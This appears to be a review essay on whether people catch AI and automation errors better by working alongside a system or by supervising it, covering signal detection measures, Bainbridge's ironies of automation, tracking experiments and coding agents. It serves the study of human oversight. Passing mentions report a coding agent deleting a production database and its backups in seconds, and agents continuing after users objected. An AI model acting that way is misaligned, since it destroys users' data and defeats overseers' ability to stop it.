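# Working Alongside AI or Supervising It: Which Role Better Preserves Human Error Detection

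## The two roles and how error detection is measured

Machines that do skilled work make mistakes, and the usual safeguard is a person who notices them. How reliably that person notices may depend on their role in the work. For example, a programmer adding a page to a shop's website where customers can compare two products could write it in small steps with an AI coding tool, asking for one function, reading it, changing a line, running it, and deciding what to do next. Or she could write down what the page must do, give the description to an AI agent (an AI system that uses tools to take a series of actions toward a goal), do something else for forty minutes, and then review a finished change to fifteen files. The page may come out the same either way, but she would encounter any mistake the AI made under very different conditions.

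A programmer who works with the machine in small steps has a *collaborative role*, in which she does part of the work or makes decisions between steps and the machine does the rest. If she hands the job over, she has a *supervisory role*, in which the machine does the work and she watches or reviews it and intervenes when something is wrong. The question is which role leaves people better able to catch the machine's errors, now and after long use.

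In *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent*, Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt (2026) offered survey respondents a choice between a clean division of labour, with a result to judge at the end, and hand-in-hand work that "costs me continuous attention" but leaves "a good grasp of the result". Among respondents who use coding agents, 34% leaned towards working hand in hand on a familiar task that is easy to check, and 78% did for an unfamiliar task in which mistakes would not be obvious. Respondents therefore seem to expect closer involvement to help when errors are hard to see. But the hand-in-hand option was worded to promise a good grasp of the result, and the survey recorded respondents' beliefs without testing them.

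The supervisory role also covers several different activities. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) observed 19 experienced developers on their own projects and compared what they did with Sheridan's older account of how people supervise autopilots and industrial robots. In Sheridan's scheme, a supervisor plans, teaches the machine, monitors it, intervenes and learns. The developers split the monitoring into sometimes watching the agent as it ran and reviewing its work once it had finished. In between, many of them waited, and one worked on other things or watched YouTube. A person who is waiting detects no errors until the review begins. When a fix was small, some developers made it themselves, which put them back in a collaborative role for a few minutes.

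### A scale between the roles

Real arrangements therefore lie on a scale. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) divides this scale into five levels by the user's role and applies all five to one request for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

| Level | User's role | Who does what in the example | How the user can step in |
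|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research; the agent suggests search queries, summarises on request and completes code | The user directs everything, and the agent acts only on request or with approval |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both work on a shared plan; the agent reads and summarises reports, the user keeps the hypotheses and the data analysis | The user edits the agent's work or takes it over at any time |
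| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and carries out the research, and asks which literature to pursue and whether its references are reliable | The user comments, pauses the agent and requests changes, but may be unable to take over |
| 4 | Approver | The agent picks its own sources and data, and asks only for things like a password or a yes to the report's format | The user approves or rejects when the agent asks |
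| 5 | Observer | The agent delivers a complete report with analysis and figures | The user can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch |

Operators and collaborators have a collaborative role in the sense defined above, while approvers and observers have a supervisory one. Consultants are the borderline case. Their role is weakly collaborative because they produce none of the work but still make decisions between steps.

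Feng and colleagues treat the level as a design decision, separate from the agent's capability. All five versions of their example use the same model, tools and request. An experiment comparing the two roles would also need to hold these constant. If people worked with a weak assistant but supervised a strong agent, any difference in error detection could come from either the role or the AI's capability.

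When Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) piloted the five roles for a developer survey in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, participants found them hard to interpret, so the researchers replaced them with a plain five-point scale from close supervision to independent work. A more serious problem is that the levels describe what users may do, which is not always what they do. An approver who reads every command before agreeing to it could know more about the work than a collaborator who accepts each suggestion unread. One participant interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) described long exchanges with an AI in which the human's replies were mostly "yes", "no" and a request to fix whatever had failed. Such exchanges count as collaboration under the definition, even though the human checks very little of the work.

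### Noticing, diagnosing and correcting

Error detection means noticing that the machine has gone wrong. If the programmer sees that her comparison page shows the wrong price for one product, she has detected an error. Finding out that the code reads the price before it converts the currency is diagnosis, and changing the code is correction. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, saw this order in eight people checking the work of AI agents. The participants checked whether the result was right, looked back through the steps for the fault, corrected it, and had the agent redo what followed.

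A person can detect an error without correcting it. In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), one person worked with a team of AI agents through three experiments. Errors that the person caught in others' work accounted for 18%, 8% and 18% of all corrections, but the person made only one fix and the agents made the rest. A measure based on repairs would have given that person a score near zero. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a classification of incidents with agents, separates failing to notice an error from failing to stop it, and includes cases in which the user noticed the error and objected but the agent carried on.

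Checking does not guarantee detection either. Dissanayake and colleagues gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent that delivered correct code, code with a visible failure, or code with a defect that passed the available checks (a *silent failure*). Participants readily found the visible failures but often missed the silent ones while feeling confident, some because they ran only generic checks and others because they misread evidence of the defect. People's sense of having been careful is therefore a poor substitute for a count of the errors they caught, and studies that only ask people how vigilant they were deserve less weight.

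Detecting errors today also differs from still being able to detect them after months of using AI. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), who are developing a commercial test of AI skills, draw on an older distinction in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*. Effects *with* a technology appear while a person is using it, and effects *of* a technology remain afterwards. The two can run in opposite directions. A programmer who has written code by hand for ten years may review an agent's work very well in her first week as a supervisor, because she is relying on skill she built in another role. A laboratory study lasting one afternoon would record her success but could not show what happens once she no longer uses that skill. One respondent to the survey by Ververs and colleagues worried about this and wanted to keep doing some work without any agent, as the only way to "be able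 to judge what an agent produces in the future".

### Hits, false alarms and delays

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat the detection of bad outputs as a problem for signal detection theory, the branch of psychology that describes how people tell a signal from noise. In an invented example, an AI produces 1,000 outputs, 20 of them wrong, and two reviewers, Anna and Boris, each check all of them. Anna catches 14 of the errors and Boris catches 8. The *hit rate* is the share of real errors a person reports, so Anna's is 70% and Boris's is 40%.

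Anna's hit rate is much higher than Boris's, but a hit rate means little without the *false alarm rate*, the share of error-free cases in which the person reports an error. Someone who rejected seven in every ten outputs at random, without reading them, would also catch 14 errors on average. In this example, Anna also objects to 196 of the 980 correct outputs, and Boris to 12.

| | Anna | Boris |
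|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 14 of 20 (70%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| False alarm rate | 196 of 980 (20%) | 12 of 980 (1.2%) |
| Objections that are justified | 14 of 210 (7%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.4 | 2.0 |

The last row gives a standard measure of how well a person tells wrong outputs from right ones:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations. Boris is better at telling errors from correct outputs, but Anna catches more errors because she objects more readily. In the theory's terms, she has a laxer criterion. If Boris loosened his criterion until he objected to 20% of the correct outputs, as Anna does, the same sensitivity would give him a hit rate of about 88%.

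This does not make Boris the better choice for every job. Replacing him with Anna catches 6 more errors at the price of 184 more false alarms, which is worth it if one missed error costs more than about 31 false alarms. In a hospital it may well; in a photo archive it probably does not. Peh and colleagues point out that a test which scores only hits rewards suspicion, and the same goes for a comparison of roles. If collaborators report more errors than supervisors, they may see more, or they may just complain more, and only the false alarms can settle which. (Where each person meets only a few errors, hit rates of 0% or 100% are common and make d′ infinite, so Peh and colleagues add half a case to each count.)

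Overall accuracy is a poor measure of error detection because errors are rare. A reviewer who approved all 1,000 outputs without reading them would catch no errors but still be right 98% of the time, more often than Boris (97.6%) or Anna (79.8%).

An overseer can also reject a wrong output by luck. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study in which language models were the overseers, therefore records a "right-reason hit" only when the overseer rejects a wrong output and names the rule that the output broke. This measure requires a little diagnosis as well as detection, and it prevents an overseer from scoring well by objecting to nearly everything.

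*Detection latency* is the time between the start of a failure and the person's report or reaction. It can matter more than any other measure. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* describes an incident in which a coding agent deleted a company's production database and the backups of its storage volumes in roughly nine seconds. A reviewer who noticed after ten seconds would have been too late to stop it.

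But a reviewer with a short latency can still miss many errors. Suppose that 8 of the 20 errors are glaring, and that both reviewers report each of these after 10 seconds. Anna also finds 6 subtle errors, which take her two minutes each, while Boris never finds them. Boris's average latency is 10 seconds and Anna's is 57. He looks almost six times as fast only because the errors he missed have no latency and so are left out of his average. Average latencies are comparable only when they cover the same errors, and on the 8 errors that both reviewers caught, they were equally quick.

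Task completion time is an even less direct measure of error detection. Zhou and colleagues had 48 people supervise agents and repair their mistakes, and found that planned stops during the task cut completion time by 13.54% compared with a single check at the end. This alone doesn't show whether people noticed more of the errors. Peh and colleagues record how long candidates take but don't count it towards the score, because a candidate who forwards the AI's output unread always finishes first.

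### Why team performance is a different measure

Many studies of people and AI measure the quality of their joint results. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) separates this from error detection, using "synergy" to mean that person and machine together do better than either would alone. Synergy is hard to reach. In a summary of earlier experiments, Peh and colleagues note that people with AI do better on average than people without it, but often do worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever is better.

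A team can improve while its human member gets worse at catching errors. Suppose Boris used to review an older AI that got 100 outputs in 1,000 wrong, and he caught 70 of those errors and missed 30. A newer AI gets 20 wrong, of which he catches 8 and misses 12. The team's error rate has fallen from 3% to 1.2%, so the arrangement looks like a success judged only by the finished work. But Boris's hit rate has dropped from 70% to 40%. That loss becomes visible only when the AI is given a kind of task it handles badly. If it again gets 100 outputs in 1,000 wrong and Boris still catches 40%, 60 errors get through, twice as many as with the older AI.

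Teams can gain in other ways that have nothing to do with the person's vigilance. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reports that combining separate human and AI judgments raises accuracy, and such a gain does not require the person to notice a single fault in the machine's work. (A "hit" in that study means that a person accepted correct advice, almost the reverse of the sense used above, so its hit rates do not belong beside Anna's and Boris's.)

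Several kinds of evidence bear on the two roles, and few measure quite the same thing. Theories of attention and skill predict when taking part should help error detection and when it should hinder it. Laboratory experiments address the question most directly, because experimenters plant the failures and can count hits and false alarms and time responses, both for people who control a system and for people who monitor it. Related experiments track how people's checking changes as they watch a machine that almost never fails. Driving simulator studies measure whether, and how quickly, drivers react when the automation fails silently. Records of Tesla drivers cover real roads and longer use, but they centre on disengagements, when the driver or the system switches the automation off, so they may miss failures the driver never noticed. Studies of chess played with engines report results for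 the team, from which researchers have to infer the human's contribution. Studies of writing, coding and medicine vary most: some count the errors people let through, some score the finished work, and some test what people can still do after the AI is removed. Usage records of AI agents show how often people approve, interrupt or take over, at a scale no experiment can match, but they cannot yield a hit rate without a reliable count of the agent's errors.

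## Why taking part could help or hinder the detection of errors

The choice between taking part in a task and supervising it arose decades before AI agents, when autopilots moved pilots from flying the aircraft to watching a computer fly it. Wickens and Kessel (1977), in *The Effects of Participatory Mode and Task Workload*, asked in which role a person is more sensitive to a malfunction. Before running an experiment, they found reasons to expect an advantage from each role.

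### What a person needs in order to notice a fault

To notice a fault, a pilot needs an *internal model* of how the aircraft normally behaves, including how much that behavior varies, and information about what the aircraft is doing now. Wickens and Kessel assume that she collects noisy evidence of a mismatch between the two and reports a fault once the evidence passes some threshold. Waiting gives her more evidence, but if she waits too long, her internal model starts to include the fault.

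Taking part should steady the internal model. A pilot who moves the stick knows what she asked of the aircraft and can compare that with what it did. A pilot watching an autopilot sees the aircraft move, but often can't tell whether the autopilot commanded the movement or a gust caused it. He has to accept a wider range of behaviour as normal, so a fault must be larger before it stands out. Suppose a fault pushes the aircraft 6 metres off its expected path, and that normal deviations from what each pilot expects have a standard deviation of 3 metres for her and 6 for him. Her sensitivity (d′) is then 2 and his is 1. If both tolerate a false alarm rate of 5%, she catches about 64% of such faults and he catches 26%. (These numbers are invented; Wickens and Kessel give only the direction.)

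She also gets information that he lacks from the feel of her own hand on the stick. The stick doesn't signal the fault directly, but if the aircraft becomes sluggish, she starts to push earlier or harder, and that change in her behaviour is evidence that something is different.

But her pushing also brings the aircraft back to where it should be, so the display looks normal again. As she compensates more, she feels more evidence of the fault but sees less of it. Wickens and Kessel cite research suggesting that people are less sensitive to feel than to sight, particularly when the two conflict, as they do when compensation succeeds. A person can therefore correct a fault without noticing it, and Wickens and Kessel mention an earlier researcher's anecdotes of this happening.

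How much this matters depends on how keen the feel is. Suppose a fault gives the eye a d′ of 2 if nobody compensates for it. If the pilot compensates fully, the eye gets nothing and the hand gets a d′ of either 1 (dull feel) or 3 (keen feel). Someone who combined the two signals perfectly would have a d′ equal to the square root of the sum of their squares:

| Share of the fault she compensates for | d′ with dull feel | d′ with keen feel |
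|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Half | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| All | 1.0 | 3.0 |

A monitor whose autopilot does not compensate for the fault keeps a d′ of 2.0 throughout. Controlling can therefore halve a person's sensitivity if her feel is dull. If her feel is keen, controlling helps, but only once she compensates for more than about three-fifths of the fault. This calculation leaves out the controller's steadier internal model. It also leaves out another clue that Wickens and Kessel count in her favour, which is that the aircraft responds differently to her actions after the fault, however much she compensates.

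Controlling also takes more attention than looking does, because the person has to choose and make movements. This leaves less attention for detecting faults if that is an extra task. The disadvantage may shrink when people are busier. If both pilots are given an unrelated task as well, the pilot who is monitoring may suffer more, because demanding tasks tend to take attention away from easy ones. The pilot who is flying has to keep looking at the information she would use to notice a fault, while the monitoring pilot can look away.

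Wickens and Kessel thought these factors interacted in ways too complex to predict precisely which role would detect errors better. In their own experiment, controllers detected errors faster, which supported the argument about feel. The experiment could not properly test the argument about internal models, because the same five people alternated between the roles and could use what they had learned as controllers when monitoring.

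### Bainbridge's argument from lost practice

What happens over years is the subject of Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, a short paper by a psychologist about operators in industrial plants. Her central argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Designers automate what they can, and keep a person to watch the machine and take over when it fails.
2. When the person has to take over, something unusual has probably gone wrong, so the job demands more skill than normal running does.
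3. Skill and knowledge develop through use and fade without it.
4. Good decisions also require a current picture of the process, which takes time to build up.
5. A person who only watches gets neither the practice nor the picture.
6. Automation therefore makes people worse at the very job for which designers kept them.

The problem worsens as machines improve, because people get less practice when failures are rarer. Bainbridge suggests that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training people.

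Steps 3, 4 and 5 are empirical claims, and Bainbridge's support for them is uneven. She cites studies in which experienced operators moved a process smoothly to a new level while inexperienced ones made it swing around the target. These studies show that skill matters, but she cites no test of her claim that it decays. For step 4, she notes that operators of manual plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Step 5 is true only if the watcher doesn't practise elsewhere, and Bainbridge recommends a short period of hands-on control in each shift or, failing that, time on a simulator. Her argument is therefore a strong case against supervising without practice, but a much weaker one against supervision in general.

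Her conclusion also does not directly cover error detection, since taking over a plant is mostly diagnosis and correction. It extends to detection only with the added premise that people notice faults using the same knowledge they use to run the process. Wickens and Kessel's internal model would supply that premise. If a supervisor's picture of normal behaviour fades with disuse, he has a vaguer standard for noticing departures from it.

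Bainbridge cites vigilance research for the claim that nobody can keep watching a display on which almost nothing happens for more than about half an hour. She adds that making operators keep a log may not help, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. Automatic control can also "camouflage" a failure by compensating for it until the trend is beyond control. This compensation can hide faults from people in either role, and a supervisor, who isn't handling the controls, can't feel it happening.

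Bainbridge's hardest case is a computer that makes better decisions than its supervisor. If it weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, nobody can check in real time that it is following its rules. The supervisor can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable, and if the plant installed the computer because human judgement was inadequate, it is unclear why that judgement should prevail. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task". Her argument assumes that checking a decision takes the same ability as making it, which is often false. Someone who could never work out the shortest route through forty towns can still see that a proposed route leaves one out, though not that a complete route is 5% longer than necessary. Her argument therefore applies to errors of quality but not to plain breaches of a requirement.

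Collaborators don't automatically have the advantage. Bainbridge writes that an operator who follows a computer's advice gets no practice in being "intelligent", and even manual operators may miss changes in variables that their own task doesn't require them to look at. A collaborator stays in practice only at the part of the work she does herself. Bainbridge also reports a concern that the supervisors of her day, most of them former manual operators, were relying on skills that their successors would never acquire.

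Experience can also mislead. Andersen et al. (2018), in *Biased decision making in realistic extra-procedural nuclear control room scenarios*, re-analysed how five crews of licensed nuclear operators handled simulated emergencies that their procedures did not fully cover. The crews made some of their errors by applying knowledge of their home plant to a simulated plant that differed from it. An operator with a precise mental model of the wrong system may do worse than one with a vague model.

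### The argument from independence

Taking part could also make errors harder to detect. A person who helped to make a result may have helped to make its mistakes, or at least accepted the assumptions behind them. That person would then judge the result by assumptions that a fresh reviewer may not share.

*Behind Human Error* (1994), a study of accidents in fields such as aviation, medicine and nuclear power, describes fixation, in which people form a view that fits the early evidence and fail to revise it as the situation changes. In one pattern, "everything is O.K.", they explain away one warning sign after another. According to the research the book summarises, it usually takes someone with a fresh point of view to break the fixation.

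The Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 is a standard example of a newcomer catching an error the crew had missed. According to Chemical Processing's *Fixing Fixation Problems in the Chemical Industry*, an incoming shift supervisor told the crew to close a particular valve. They replied that it wasn't the problem, but he insisted, and closing it stopped the leak. This example doesn't show how often newcomers catch errors, because shift changes at which the newcomer noticed nothing are rarely retold.

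The strength of the argument depends on how many errors come from shared assumptions. In a hypothetical set of 100 errors, a collaborator catches 80% of the ordinary ones, because she knows the work well, but only 10% of those that follow from an assumption she shares. A fresh reviewer knows the work less well and catches 55% of both kinds, or 55 errors in total. The collaborator catches 66 if 20 of the errors come from shared assumptions, about the same number as the reviewer if 36 do, and only 45 if 50 do.

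People seem to judge their own reasoning less critically than other people's. In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2015) had participants argue for their answers to reasoning problems and then judge arguments presented as other people's, one of which was secretly their own. Of those who did not notice, more than half rejected their own argument, and they rejected invalid ones more often than valid ones. They had no new knowledge the second time, only a different belief about whose argument it was. However, Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* notes that about half of the participants spotted the trick and were excluded from the analysis, and that these tended to be the better reasoners. Some of the rest may not have been paying attention.

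Breast cancer screening provides much more data, because two people often read the same mammogram. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, which covers 99,013 mammograms, the first reader's decisions led to the detection of 616 cancers. A second reader who did not know those decisions added 82 more, but also caused 530 more women without cancer to be recalled for tests. Some of the gain in detection may come from looking twice, because the study did not compare the second reader with a second look by the same person.

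Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, come closer to testing independence itself. They compared second readers in England who could see the first reader's decision with those who could not, across 1.1 million women. When the first reader had recalled a woman, second readers disagreed 33% of the time if they could see that decision and 39% if they couldn't. When the first reader had found nothing, seeing the decision made almost no difference. Cancer detection did not clearly differ between the two groups either. Other differences between the screening centres may have affected these results, and a Dutch study that Cooper and colleagues cite did find higher sensitivity when second readers worked blind (83% against 76%). Still, the English second readers were swayed mainly by recalls, which is awkward for the argument from independence because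 that argument depends on an earlier "all clear" making people miss things.

A newcomer also lacks context. Surgery offers a rough test because anaesthetists sometimes hand over to a colleague in the middle of an operation. *Lack of association between intraoperative handoff of care and postoperative complications* describes two opposing effects of a handover: communication can fail, but the new person is rested and more vigilant. Zou, Chen and Zhang (2026) pooled 14 studies in *Does intraoperative anesthesia handovers associated with adverse outcomes?* and found that patients with a handover had a 44% higher risk of death or serious complications in hospital. The only randomised trial among the 14 found no increase, which suggests that longer and riskier operations explain at least part of the difference. These studies measure harm to patients, not errors noticed, so they can't show that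 the two effects cancel out, but they give little reason to expect a large net benefit from bringing in someone new alone.

Someone new to the work can still make the same mistakes as the person who did it. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson tested whether programs that different people write to the same specification fail independently. The programs did not, and The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) recounts that separate authors sometimes made the same mistake. One guess, offered on Regehr's blog, is that people make similar mistakes when the difficulty lies in the specification they share, and different ones when it lies deep inside their own solutions.

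A supervisor is often not a fresh reviewer. The programmer who describes her comparison page to an agent and returns forty minutes later did not take part in the work, but she wrote the description. If it rests on a mistaken assumption, she is no more independent of the mistake than a collaborator would be. The argument from independence therefore supports bringing in another person, but it supports the supervisory role only for errors that arise after the supervisor hands over the work.

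### What could replace the control stick

Wickens and Kessel studied people tracking a target on a screen, and Bainbridge wrote about industrial plants, so extending their conclusions to work on text, code or plans is an inference. People doing that work have no control stick to feel, but knowing how the work came about plausibly helps them detect errors, as the feel of the stick does in tracking.

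Suppose the programmer builds her comparison page step by step and rejects the idea of storing prices overnight, because the shop changes them at noon. If the AI later adds code that stores prices, she will notice it immediately, whereas a reviewer who doesn't know about that decision sees a sensible way to make the page faster. She has also seen the intermediate steps, so she may remember that the prices came in two currencies and expect a conversion somewhere. And she knows that by "price" she meant what the customer pays after any discount. A supervisor who wrote the description also knows what "price" was meant to cover, but he doesn't know the intermediate steps or the rejected options unless he goes back through the agent's logs.

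Programmers can also compensate for an AI's errors. Suppose the AI writes a function that returns prices in cents instead of euros. The programmer sees a price a hundred times too high, divides by 100 in her own code, and moves on. The page now shows the correct price, but nobody has fixed the function. She may never think of it as an error by the AI, just as the pilot may never notice that she is pushing harder.

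The parallel with flying is imperfect in two ways. First, an aircraft's movement is over in a moment, but a reviewer can reread code and run it again, which should narrow the collaborator's advantage if the reviewer takes the time. Second, an aircraft in working order responds to the same input in much the same way every time, while an AI tool may answer the same request differently. Even a close collaborator will therefore have less precise expectations of the tool than a pilot has of an aircraft.

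To catch errors, a collaborator also has to have thought about the work. Bainbridge cites memory research in which people remembered material better the more they had processed its meaning, and she wonders how much operators learn from a display so clear that it needs no thought. A collaborator who accepts AI suggestions without reading them may likewise learn little about the work.

Proofreading experiments give conflicting evidence on whether earlier exposure to a text helps people find errors in it. *Lexical Stress and Linguistic Predictability Influence Proofreading Behavior* reviews some experiments in which reading a passage beforehand made people better at finding errors and another in which it made them worse. People who had typed out a passage became more likely to notice misspellings in it, but people who had used it to compose an essay did not. However, finding misspellings requires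 little knowledge of what the writer intended or rejected.

### When each role should win

Taken together, the theories predict no overall winner. They do predict which conditions should favour which role.

| Condition | Role that should detect more | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The fault changes how the system responds to the person's own actions | Collaborative | She has to act differently, and can notice that she is doing so |
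| The fault is a gradual drift that she can correct without changing how she works | Supervisory | Her own actions carry little information about it, and her corrections may hide it |
| The person's share of the work is demanding and nothing else competes for attention | Supervisory | Watching leaves more attention for faults |
| Unrelated tasks compete for attention | Collaborative | Her part of the work keeps her looking at the relevant information |
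| The error follows from an assumption made during the work | Supervisory | The supervisor did not take part in making it |
| The error follows from the original instructions | Neither | Both people may share the assumption, so someone else has to check |
| The person has worked in the same role for years | Collaborative | She stays in practice, at least for the parts she does |

Real work often combines several of these conditions, and the theories offer no way to weigh them. A long coding task may be demanding, full of assumptions and part of a job that someone has done for years. For such a task, the argument from independence supports using a reviewer who stayed out of the work, while Bainbridge's argument supports using one who still writes code. The same person could meet both criteria by reviewing work she had no part in while doing similar work elsewhere. An Australian Transport Safety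 Bureau interview study of how flight crews manage errors likewise lists both maintaining a mental model of the flight and cross-checking by other crew members among the components of error detection.

The prediction about long use is the hardest to test. Wickens and Kessel expected controllers to have a larger advantage if different people filled the two roles, because the monitors could then no longer draw on a model they had built while controlling. Bainbridge's reasoning implies that the gap should widen further as supervisors lose their skills, and further still when people who never did the work replace them. A short experiment in which everyone alternates between the roles cannot show these effects.

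## Laboratory experiments that compare controlling with monitoring

The first direct comparisons of the two roles contradicted each other. In 1969 the engineer L. R. Young had people report sudden changes in how a system on a screen responded to its controls. Some steered the system by hand and others only watched, and the watchers took two to five times as long to notice a change. Ephrath and Curry (1977), in *Detection by pilots of system failures during instrument landings*, found the reverse. Pilots landing a simulated aircraft in poor visibility noticed a failure significantly faster when the autopilot was flying the affected axis than when they were flying it themselves. According to Gawron's (2019) review, *Is Something Wrong?*, the pilots were 15 professionals, and the only failures they missed altogether were on an axis they were flying by hand.

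The two experiments differed in ways that probably explain much of this. Young's monitors watched the display of another person steering, rather than an autopilot, and that person's adjustments to each change removed some of the visible evidence of it. His controllers also had to steer differently after a change, and they could notice themselves doing so. In Ephrath's landing experiments, according to Wickens and Kessel, the failure was a gradual displacement of the flight path. The controls still worked normally, and a pilot could correct the displacement without changing how he flew.

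### Five student pilots and a changing stick

Wickens and Kessel, whose theoretical analysis predicted advantages for both roles, ran their own experiment to resolve the contradiction. Five student pilots each worked in both roles. As controllers, they used a stick to keep a cursor on a target that moved around a small screen, while random disturbances pushed the cursor. As monitors, they watched a simulated autopilot do the same task. Wickens and Kessel adjusted the autopilot for each participant until its tracking error matched his own, so that the cursor followed the target equally closely in both roles.

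The failure was a sudden change in what the stick did. In the notation of control engineering, the cursor responded to the stick according to

(1 − a)/s + a/s²

In the first term, the stick's position sets the cursor's speed, and in the second it sets the cursor's acceleration. Normally *a* was 0.3, so the stick mostly set the speed. During a failure, *a* jumped to 0.9, and the cursor became slow to start and hard to stop. The autopilot didn't adapt, but a person could.

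Participants pressed a trigger when they noticed a failure. A press within six seconds counted as a hit, and if nobody pressed, the system returned to normal. Wickens and Kessel divided the rest of each trial into six-second windows to count false alarms. After two days of practice, each participant faced 30 failures in each role with no other task, then 60 more in each role while using his other hand to keep a second, unstable cursor centred. The cursor task was set to either easy or difficult.

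The results without the second task are as follows. The averages and the sensitivities (d′) are calculated from the participants' individual rates.

| Participant | Hits when controlling | False alarms when controlling | Hits when monitoring | False alarms when monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C.W. | 41% | 7% | 73% | 13% |
| E.L. | 77% | 5% | 83% | 12% |
| R.S. | 47% | 27% | 53% | 28% |
| T.O. | 27% | 11% | 53% | 12% |
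| M.A. | 50% | 8% | 83% | 6% |
| Average | 48% | 12% | 69% | 14% |

All five participants caught more failures when monitoring than when controlling. The average rates give a d′ of about 1.2 for controlling and 1.6 for monitoring, so they caught more not just because they pressed the trigger more readily. E.L. is the exception, since his extra false alarms outweigh his extra hits. Wickens and Kessel describe the controllers as "only slightly less accurate", but they used a summary measure on which the gap looks small. The hit rates differ by 21 percentage points, which is more than slight. That difference is uncertain, though, because each individual rate is based on about 30 failures and could easily be off by nine points.

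Reports were unreliable in both roles. Failures were present roughly a fifth of the time, so at these rates controllers would have raised almost as many false alarms as correct ones.

The controllers were faster, however, and this was the clearest result of the experiment. All five participants responded sooner when controlling.

### Weighing speed against accuracy

The controllers' average latency excludes the many failures they missed, so it may overstate their speed. Wickens and Kessel partly avoided this problem by also plotting the share of failures detected by each moment after onset. The controllers' share rose steeply in the first second or so and then much more slowly, while the monitors' share rose steadily. The controllers therefore seem to have had a real early advantage, but the monitors later overtook them.

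Which role did better therefore depends on how quickly a failure does damage. The monitors' later detections are useless if the damage is done within two seconds. But when there is a minute to correct the failure, the controllers' speed is no advantage, and the monitors catch 21 more failures in every 100.

In a paper on their next experiment, Kessel and Wickens, in *The Internal Model*, made this trade explicit with a single score:

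score = 10 × A − latency in seconds

A is the area under the curve that relates hits to false alarms. It ranges from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect detection, so an increase of 0.1 in A is equivalent to one second. Assuming the usual normal curves, the average rates in the 1977 experiment correspond to an A of about 0.79 for controllers and 0.87 for monitors. On this scale, the monitors' greater accuracy is equivalent to about three-quarters of a second.

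On this score, the controllers did slightly better than the monitors in 1977. But if accuracy had counted for twice as much, they would have needed to be a second and a half faster than the monitors just to match them. Kessel and Wickens based the weighting on how widely the two measures varied in their data and called its units "somewhat arbitrary". It doesn't reflect how much harm a late or missed detection would do in any real job.

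### Where the controllers' speed came from

Wickens and Kessel attributed the controllers' faster detection of failures to the feel of the stick. After a failure, controllers began to move the stick faster before they reported the failure. Faster movement shortly after the failure was also modestly correlated with quicker reports. This evidence shows that the cue was available but not that people used it, since a more attentive participant might have both moved and reported sooner.

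A later experiment tested the explanation more directly. Gawron recounts that Kessel and Wickens compared a stick that resisted the hand with one that moved freely. They expected the free stick to make detection worse, because it gave less to feel, but it did not. This suggests that force on the hand was not essential, though it doesn't rule out feel, because a person can still sense where her hand is without resistance. Controllers also know what they have just asked the system to do, and that knowledge would be the same with either stick.

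### Skill that carries over in one direction

In *The Transfer of Failure-Detection Skills between Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Systems*, Kessel and Wickens (1982) used the same kind of task but split 18 people into three groups instead of having everyone alternate between the roles. One group controlled for three days and then monitored for three. Another monitored first and then controlled. The last group monitored on all six days.

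This time the controllers were both faster and more accurate, so the 1977 trade-off between speed and accuracy disappeared. Their lead on the combined score was about five times as large as in 1977.

Wickens and Kessel had predicted that the controllers' lead over the monitors would grow if different people filled the two roles, because they expected the monitors to do worse. Kessel and Wickens report that the monitors did about as well as before and the controllers did much better. They attribute this to alternating having interfered with the controllers' learning: people who also had to monitor learned to rely on the display, even when their own movements offered a better cue. This explanation is tentative because it rests on comparing small groups of different people in separate experiments.

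The results of switching roles are more informative:

- People who had controlled for three days became better monitors than people who were new to the task.
- People who had already monitored for three days became no better at monitoring in the next three.
- People who had monitored first had a small advantage on their first day of controlling, which was not statistically reliable and had gone by the second day.

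The group that monitored throughout got no benefit from three extra days of monitoring, so something about controlling in particular must have helped the former controllers, not just the extra time with the equipment. According to the published abstract, the former controllers relied on different perceptual cues from monitors who had never controlled, so they had apparently learned what to look for.

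Past practice at controlling helped people detect failures when they later monitored. But in the second half of the experiment, these former controllers still detected failures less well than people who were controlling.

For training, this implies that future supervisors should first do the work by hand, and that more time supervising is a poor substitute. It also supports one step in Bainbridge's argument about lost practice, that doing a task teaches people what they need to oversee it. It doesn't support her claim that the skill fades, because the former controllers started monitoring immediately, did so for only three days, and weren't tested again after a month. An employer who relied on this result to give supervisors manual practice only once, at the start of their careers, would be assuming that the benefit lasts.

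### Workload and useful cues

Gawron quotes two attempts to define when each role should be better for detecting failures. One is a guideline Sheridan proposed in 1976. Under it, a person should steer when the visible error alone gives her too little information, or when her own inputs help her adapt quickly. She should monitor when steering is noisy, or when it takes so much attention that she can't look at other displays where the failure would show.

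In Rouse's 1981 account, controlling helps only if it provides cues that reveal the failure and the workload is low enough for the person to use them. Otherwise, it only takes attention away from looking for failures. Gawron finds this an "eminently plausible" explanation of why controllers did better in simple tracking tasks and monitors did better in simulated landings.

The condition about cues fits the experiments well. In the experiments by Young and by Wickens and Kessel, the system's response to the operator's hand movements changed, and controllers detected the change faster than monitors. Monitors did better with Ephrath's failures, which left the controls working normally.

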